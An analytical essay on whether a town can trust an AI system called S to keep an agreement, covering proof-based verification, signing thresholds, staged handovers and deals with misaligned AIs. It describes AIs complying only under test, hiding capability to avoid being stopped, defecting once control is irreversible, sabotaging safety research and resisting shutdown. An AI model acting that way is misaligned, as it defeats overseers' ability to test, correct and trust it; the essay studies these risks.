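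*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to a line of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Sensible agents would continue forever. But if each takes the best option whose value it can prove in PA, an agent may be unable to trust the next in line.

S can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. PA+1 is PA with an added axiom that PA contains no contradiction. If a finite calculation can settle whether b is permitted, PA could prove a false answer only by contradicting itself. If S reasons in PA+1, it can therefore trust a successor that reasons in PA. But each new successor needs a weaker system than the last, so a line of agents that starts with PA+10 reaches plain PA after ten replacements. S could instead copy its filter into every successor without trying to prove that the filter works, but its successors could then never improve their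 logic.

Carelessly weakening the standard of proof causes a different failure. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that in one formal model, simple approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle or let an agent put off an important task forever, a failure they call the procrastination paradox. For example, each day's version of S might leave the dam alone because it has proved that a later version will repair it.

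S could settle for being fairly sure of each successor, but small risks add up over many rewrites. If each of 500 rewrites has an independent 1% chance of losing the filter, the filter has less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* nevertheless warns that the formal logic in these models is a poor fit for most of the world outside a computer chip. S might prove which commands its successor will send to the pumps, but it can't prove in the same way that the pumps will carry them out.

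The Löbian obstacle is less of a problem for the town. It prevents S from vouching for reasoning as strong as its own, but the town is not limited to PA. Nearly all mathematicians believe that what PA proves about whole numbers is true, and anyone who believes this can conclude that every plan PA proves to be permitted is in fact permitted, which S cannot. Suppose the town can see from S's code that S carries out a plan only after finding a PA proof that the plan is permitted. If S always has some permitted plan, the town can conclude that Keep(n) holds for every n without predicting any of S's plans. The town also has to check that the proof requirement still applies when S creates a successor.

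### Where people differ from programs

Critch describes reading each other's source code as "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Levine observes that people have only partial access to one another's intentions, through cues like tone of voice and facial expression, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. If S worked like FairBot, it would look for a proof that the town will cooperate. The town has no code to reason about, so S would find no proof and would defect, however well the town understood S.

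The town could let a simple program act for it, such as a controller that opens a canal gate for S in every week when the water meter reads at least 40%. S could prove what the controller will do, as long as nobody can interfere with it. If officials can secretly override the controller, S can learn nothing from its code about whether the gate will open.

People are also very bad at long proof searches. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of 100 characters, too many for anyone to search through for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean what their programs' searches would find, without running the searches.

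But S can search for a proof of Keep(7) on the town's behalf. If it finds one, it can hand it over, and an ordinary computer can check it in a time that depends mainly on the proof's length. This avoids the problem of selected evidence in the previous section, because a valid proof of Keep(7) establishes Keep(7) whatever S's motives are.

The proof removes the logical doubt, but the town still has to be sure that the sentence S proved means what the town thinks it means. It also has to be sure of two empirical facts, that the code is genuine and that the machine runs it correctly. If the town is 99% sure of each of these three things, and they are independent, it can be about 97% sure that S will comply.

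If S is a neural network, there may be no short proof to hand over. A record of S's run on input 7 is always a proof, but checking it would take about as long as running S.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the town is 80% sure of Keep(7), and a search for a proof of it fails. If the search would have succeeded in only 5% of the cases in which S complies, the town's probability should fall to 0.76 / 0.96, or about 79%. If it would have succeeded in 90% of them, the probability should fall to 0.08 / 0.28, or about 29%. So the town has to estimate how likely the search was to find a proof if S complies, which is also a question of logical uncertainty.

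Some true statements are especially hard for a limited search to confirm. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. The program always cooperates with DupocBot because its search for such a proof fails. To prove that the program will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that this search fails, and that proof may exceed DupocBot's length limit. Whether it fits depends on the unsolved question of whether a proof system can show, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Of the 78 pairings among their 12 programs, 69 have a proved outcome and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

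Levine suggests using logical induction here. FairBotₖ either finds its proof within the limit or treats its opponent as a defector. While the search for a proof continues, a logical inductor, whose prices no fast trader can exploit for unlimited profit, would instead give a probability that the opponent will cooperate. The town would therefore use the price of Keep(n) until there is a proof.

Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots will cooperate, but replacing proofs with prices inside the programs would lose this guarantee. Suppose two programs each cooperate when their price for the other's cooperation is above 0.9. If both prices are near 1, both programs cooperate and the prices are accurate. If both prices are near 0, both programs defect and the prices are still accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which outcome will occur.

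Levine also poses an open problem about how long proofs need to be. Suppose someone has a proof of k symbols that "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem P has a proof, but nobody knows how many symbols long the shortest one might be. Levine asks for an upper bound with explicit constants, and for a specific value of k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. As a first step, he proposes writing out two simple agents in a weak proof system and finding the smallest proof-length limit at which they cooperate.

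The existing theorems show that a threshold exists without giving its value. In one step of the Lean version, Duclaux and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 16 to bound the length of the proof a system needs to confirm one of its own proofs. Ignoring constants, confirming a proof of 100 symbols could take up to 10³² symbols. The true figure may be far smaller, but until someone finds a better bound, a town whose program can search proofs of up to a million symbols can't tell whether that limit is high enough.

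## How sure to be before signing

The town can get a probability for Keep(n) from a record, from reading the code, or from a proof. Whether that probability is high enough to sign depends on how much the town would gain if S kept the terms and how much it would lose if S broke them.

### The signing threshold

Let G be how much better off the town will be if it signs and S keeps the terms. Let L be how much worse off it will be if it signs and S breaks them. Both are comparisons with having no agreement. If p is the probability of Keep(n), the expected result of signing is

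pG − (1 − p)L.

Refusing has an expected result of 0, so the town should sign only if p is greater than

L / (G + L).

This is the signing threshold. Suppose G is $10 million. If a breach would cost $90 million, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. The threshold rises to 0.99 if a breach would cost $990 million, and to 0.999 if it would cost $9,990 million.

Higher stakes also make the decision more sensitive to errors in p. Each row below compares a forecast with S's actual compliance rate.

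| Loss from a breach | Threshold | Forecast | Expected result at the forecast | Real rate | Expected result at the real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.9 | 95% | +5 | 85% | −5 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 99.5% | +5 | 98.5% | −5 |
| 9,990 | 0.999 | 99.95% | +5 | 99.85% | −5 |

In the first row, an error of ten percentage points in the forecast turns a good decision into an equally bad one, while in the last row an error of a tenth of a point is enough. Few forecasters have a long enough record to show whether the events they call 99.95% likely happen 99.95% or 99.85% of the time.

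Even a valid proof may not make a town sure enough to sign. In the previous section, a town that was 99% sure of each of three assumptions behind a proof could be about 97% sure that S would comply. Signing at that confidence is worth +7 if the town would lose 90 when S breaks the agreement, but −20 if it would lose 990.

The threshold also depends on what happens if the town refuses. Suppose that, compared with today, the town will be 10 better off if S keeps the agreement, 990 worse off if S breaks it, and 900 worse off if the town refuses, because S will then take a lot of water. Then G is 910, L is 90, and the threshold falls from 99% to 9%. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the related point that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for humans may be less than they had before the AI existed.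 The town could therefore be right to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than if S had never been built.

All of this assumes that S does not react to the threshold itself. If it does, the town needs the gradual signing rule described earlier.

### How many trials a high threshold takes

Suppose the town wants to use trials to show that S breaks fewer than 1 in 1,000 agreements. If the breach rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the trials were independent, the chance of n trials without a breach would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So after about 3,000 trials with no breach, the town can put the rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce no breaches in that many trials at most 5% of the time.

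| Threshold | Breach rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no breach | Time at one trial a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 29 | About 7 months |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 57 years |

A single breach would raise the last requirement to about 4,700 trials. S's five years without a breach are 260 weeks, which put the breach rate below about 1.1%. That would not quite justify a threshold of 0.99, even if future weeks were like past ones.

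The signing rule requires only a probability that S will comply, which is less strict than requiring 95% confidence. If the town starts by treating every breach rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its probability that S will comply next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n trials without a breach. This reaches 0.999 after 998 trials. The result depends on that starting assumption, and a more suspicious town would need more trials.

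Trials that share a hidden condition do not count separately. Suppose the town runs 100 trials in each of 30 test set-ups, and an unnoticed feature of each set-up decides all 100 of its results. Each group of 100 is a correlated cluster, a set of claims that are either all true or all false, so the town has only 30 independent results. From these it can conclude only that the breach rate is below about 9.5%, a limit almost a hundred times weaker than 3,000 independent results would give. If one condition decides all 3,000 results, the town has in effect run one trial, which rules out only breach rates above 95%.

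The most worrying condition the trials share is that they were all tests. Suppose the town assigns a 98% probability to S complying everywhere and 2% to S complying only in tests. S would have a perfect record in either case, so the 2% wouldn't shrink after 3,000 trials or 3 million. The probability of Keep(n) would stay at 98%, which is below the threshold for a loss of 990.

Signing an agreement can change the conditions the forecast was based on. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that deploying an AI system changes the world it works in, so data from before deployment no longer match the conditions afterwards.

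Tests can also give S a reason to hide what it can do. In Mohseni's model, humans would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it, and such AIs are not too common. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing, and η the chance that a test exposes the concealment. In the equilibria the paper considers, where nobody acts at random, every highly capable AI hides its capability if it has to give up less than (1 − η)V to do so. With V at 100 and η at 20%, that threshold is 80. An AI that cares about humans hides too, because it also values continuing, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni concludes that a decision to stop an AI should not depend on capability alone.

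### Stages, simple terms or a single transfer

If the town can't be sure enough that S will comply, it may be able to change the agreement. Suppose S wants control of the whole reservoir, and the town would gain 10 from handing it over if S complied and lose 990 if S didn't. To hand over everything at once, the town would have to be 99% sure that S will comply before seeing S use any of that control.

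The town could instead hand over control in 100 equal stages, gaining 0.1 from each stage if S complies and losing 9.9 if it does not. The ratio of loss to gain in each stage is the same as before, but the town can now stop after the first breach. Suppose S will either comply throughout, with probability q, or break the terms at the first stage. The expected result of starting is then 10q − 9.9(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 50%. The first stage is worth more than 0.1 because, if S complies, the town can continue with a better idea of what S will do.

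This works only if the town notices each breach before the next stage and can take back the control it has given.

Simple terms, such as a rule that the water must stay above a certain mark, don't change L but make p easier to estimate. The relevant code may be short enough to analyse, a proof is more likely to exist, and both sides can tell whether a breach has occurred. The danger, as with the intake pipe, is that S keeps the simple rule but the town still runs short of water.

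| Design | What it improves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small reversible stages | Limits the loss from an early breach and gives feedback | S can wait for a stage that matters |
| Simple terms | Makes compliance easier to forecast and check | The terms may miss what the town needs |
| One irreversible transfer | Delivers the whole gain at once | The town learns nothing until it is too late |

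### Why the last decisive stage is different

Now suppose the stages are unequal. S takes over ten controls, one at a time. The first nine are pumps that the town can switch off. For each pump, the town gains 1 if S complies and loses 9 if it does not. The tenth control is the dam gate. The town again gains 1 if S complies, but it can no longer stop S once S has the gate, and it loses 909 if S does not comply. The total gain is still 10 and the total loss is still 990.

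The threshold for handing over the gate is 909/910, or about 99.9%. This is higher than the 99% threshold for transferring everything at once, because by then the town has collected most of the gain but still faces almost all of the possible loss.

The first nine stages provide little evidence about the tenth. Suppose the town began with a 90% chance that S would comply throughout, a 5% chance that it would break the terms early, and a 5% chance that it would wait to break them until it had the gate. Nine clean stages rule out the early breach, but they raise the chance that S is waiting only slightly, to 5/95, or 5.3%. The expected result of handing over the gate is then about −47, so the town would do better to stop at nine pumps and keep nine-tenths of the gain.

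Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, each does better by defecting in the tenth round, when nobody can retaliate. The usual fix is to hide the number of rounds. But a player who becomes strong enough to ignore retaliation can tell that the game is over. Their historical example is the European powers that drove Native Americans off land that treaties had guaranteed them. S could recognise the dam gate as the last round without being told.

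Refusing the last stage can also weaken the earlier ones. If S keeps the terms only because it hopes to get the gate, it loses its reason once it learns that it won't get it. The nine pumps alone must then bring S enough each season to make the agreement worth keeping.

S may also reach a decisive stage by growing more powerful, even if the town hands over nothing. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, humans can stop the AI's development and keep their current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They stop if the new terms would be worse for them, even when some division of the later gains would have left both sides better off. A binding promise about the later terms would prevent this loss. But it would have to constrain an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms would reflect each side's bargaining power when they were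 set. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while humans can still stop the AI.

### The case that a superintelligence will not keep its promises

Some arguments about deals with AI concern whether keeping the terms would serve S's goals, and others concern whether the town can forecast S's choice at all. Yudkowsky and Soares use both kinds to argue against letting an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to share the universe's resources with humanity.

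Yudkowsky and Soares begin with honour. People who deal with each other repeatedly benefit from a reputation for keeping promises. Evolution could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI will produce the same distaste. They also note that human honour often fails when one side is far stronger, although some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously.

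Once an AI is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking the agreement, and sharing the universe would leave it with fewer resources. If it does not value keeping its promise as an end in itself, it has no reason to keep it.

One reply is that both sides might want a binding deal. For example, the AI might need human help to avoid being destroyed by a rival AI within months. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, even if the AI could bind itself, humans could not tell whether it had. They compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. G is $2,000 and L is $8,000, so a buyer needs to be 80% sure that the car works. A seller who notices that the buyer can't tell whether a car works will bring out a broken one. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but humans couldn't check the tools either.

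Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents who understand each other well enough can make binding deals, as FairBots do. An AI would then have an incentive to become the kind that keeps its word, since humans would release no other kind. But Yudkowsky and Soares think humans lack this understanding and could not get it by reading a young AI's present intentions, because they would need to forecast how the superintelligence it later becomes will behave. They cautiously compare this to adults who do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

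The argument is strongest for the town if S is a neural network that will keep changing. It is weaker if S is a program whose filter the town can verify and whose successors must keep that filter. These conditions are hard to meet, and today's AI systems do not meet them.

### Deals with AIs that are unlikely to win

People who favour deals with misaligned AIs usually have weaker systems in mind. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining major control over the future.

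An early misaligned AI has poor alternatives to a deal. It probably can't take over, and a more capable model will soon replace it. That successor may have different goals and no reason to reward it. The early AI could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do secretly what its own developers failed to do openly. Humans can offer it a deal now. Redwood Research suggests a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, with most of the money held back until people can judge whether the AI cooperated. In return, the AI might demonstrate that it is misaligned, report security flaws, or stop sabotaging safety research.

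In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) defines the AI's incentive to comply as the expected value of its best compliant option minus that of its best non-compliant option. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI and has a 1% chance of success, while a deal is worth 5 and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that humans will pay. Its incentive to comply is 3 − 1 = 2. If its chance of takeover rises to 10%, the incentive becomes 3 − 10 = −7.

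A commenter objected that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain far more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the proposal covers AIs without a decisive advantage, "Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000". Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. The two sides disagree less about superintelligence than their titles suggest, and the practical question is how to tell when an AI is no longer weak.

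How sure the humans need to be depends as much on what they are buying as on how strong the AI is. If a report of a security flaw is worth 10 and the town pays 1 in advance, G is 9 and L is 1, so the threshold is only 10%. If the town pays after checking the report, it hardly needs a forecast. But the town can check a promise not to seize the dam only by waiting. Redwood Research hopes that an AI would keep such promises because its payment depends on humans remaining in control. That incentive weakens as the AI's other prospects improve. Even a checked report is risky if it persuades the town to relax its security, since S may have revealed one flaw to keep the town from finding another.

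There is a little experimental evidence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether it would then stop deceiving them. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection directly to Fish. The test therefore shows that an offer can matter, but not that payment does. It is also weak evidence of how an AI with a realistic chance of taking control would behave.

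### Barriers to trade

Redwood Research draws on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational opponents sometimes fight when a deal would be better for both. Each side may hide information to get better terms. The two sides may want something they can't divide, though Fearon thought this rare. Or one side may be unable to commit to the terms. An early AI faces the problem of hidden information as soon as talks begin, because admitting that it is misaligned gives its developers a reason to retrain it.

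It may also be unclear who has agreed. Transformer points out that a promise made in one conversation with a model might not bind the same model in other conversations. The town therefore needs Keep(n) to cover every copy of S that can reach the pumps. Payment can also create a bad incentive. If the town pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, S could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

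Other critics think that humans should not bargain at all. One commenter on Nardo's proposal thought people were very unlikely to bargain successfully with systems known to be excellent at manipulation, and feared that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. Another replied that if an AI is scheming, something has already gone badly wrong, so a deal is a way to limit the damage. Both could be right, which would favour fixed public offers over private negotiation.

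### Whether self-interest restrains a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for humans may have reasons not to take everything. Humans might be able to punish theft. If they can't, they might move to the territory of a rival superintelligence. If they can't do that either, a patient superintelligence might leave them able to produce things it wants. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires all three restraints to fail.

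The argument about patience resembles Mancur Olson's account of why a secure autocrat taxes people instead of robbing them. Let a be what the superintelligence gets by taking everything this season, b what it gets each season from a moderate tax, and c what it gets each season after it has ruined people's reason to produce. Let δ be its discount factor, the value today of receiving one unit next season. It prefers the tax if

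δ ≥ (a − b) / (a − c).

If a = 100, b = 40 and c = 10, the tax is better when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be more patient than that.

Taxation is still a breach. In this version of the model, the superintelligence never trades, because it always gains more by taking without giving anything in return. If S takes 40% of the town's share every season and leaves the rest, its behaviour matches the model's prediction and Keep(n) is false.

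Even Thompson's bleakest case leads to honest trade. The superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Until it pays them in advance, humans produce only what they need to survive. It pays if it is patient enough, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Payment in advance removes most of the need to forecast S, but it would protect only future goods, such as repairs by the town's engineers, and not the water already in the reservoir.

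These incentive arguments require the town to know roughly what S wants, but not what its code will do in a particular situation. They also depend on S wanting something from humans. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence could still gain from human work because its own time is better spent elsewhere. Mohseni replies that human work must be worth more to the AI than the resources humans need.

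Let θ be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without humans. Let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let γ be the damage humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a share of its full output. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them that well off only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose humans need 20% of the resources and the AI could produce 95% of its output alone. Human help is then worth only 5%, which is less than the 20% they need. If humans could also destroy 20% of the AI's output, their total leverage would be 25%, and an acceptable bargain may exist. But if the AI's output grows tenfold and the damage humans can do stays the same, the share they can destroy, γ, falls to 2%. Their total leverage is then 7%, and the bargain fails.

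After that, humans depend on the AI caring about them. If it can do everything alone, the weight it gives to human welfare must be at least κx / (κx + 0.63), where κ is the output it gets from all the resources and 0.63 is human welfare before AI. With x at 20%, the minimum is 76% when κ is 10 and 99.7% when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units, and that near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than the human need for them. In that case the town must again forecast what S values.

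Two common replies are that an AI that does not need humans has no reason to harm them, and that the law will protect them. Mohseni agrees with the first if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, but S might outbid people for land and energy. As for the second, somebody has to enforce the law, and if humans no longer can, the enforcer is either another AI or a constraint inside S.

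### Agreeing while nobody knows who will win

A different argument favours signing early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals between individuals and between major powers, all made while both sides are unsure how the future will turn out. Suppose two powers each have a 50% chance of gaining 10,000 units of resources and otherwise end up with 1. If each values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. The stronger side stops preferring this agreement once its chance of winning exceeds about 92%.

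The town and S could make a similar deal over who will control the reservoir, but only if S is also unsure of the outcome and prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble. A smarter S may know its chances much better than the town does, so if S offers an even split, the town should consider why before signing.

Uncertainty gives both sides a reason to sign but does not give the eventual winner a reason to comply. Forethought suggests that the two sides grow together and punish small breaches as they go. This works only if each side can observe the other, both care enough about the future, and no single breach is decisive. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served a similar purpose by limiting defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. Forethought warns that a power might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away.

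Short agreements with regular renegotiation limit the damage from a bad forecast, but if one side has become stronger by the renewal date, the new terms will favour it. Both sides can foresee this and may race to be the stronger one, which could destroy the original agreement.

### Whether S can trust the town

S has a signing threshold too. If cooperating costs S 10 and the town promises to pay 100 afterwards, S should accept if it thinks the chance of payment is above 10%. If it puts the chance at 5%, the town has to promise more than 200. Redwood Research notes that a larger offer can make up for some distrust, but a very large one may itself be hard to believe.

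An AI has an unusual reason to doubt a signed contract. Its developer controls its training data and everything it sees, so the contract could be a forgery (Potham 2026, *Making Credible Deals With AI*). Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes an "honesty string", a phrase that a company would publicly promise to use only when telling an AI the truth. It also proposes compensating AIs that are harmed by helping. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* has a similar aim. The town might find it easier to pay S in small instalments as S completes each piece of work, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once.
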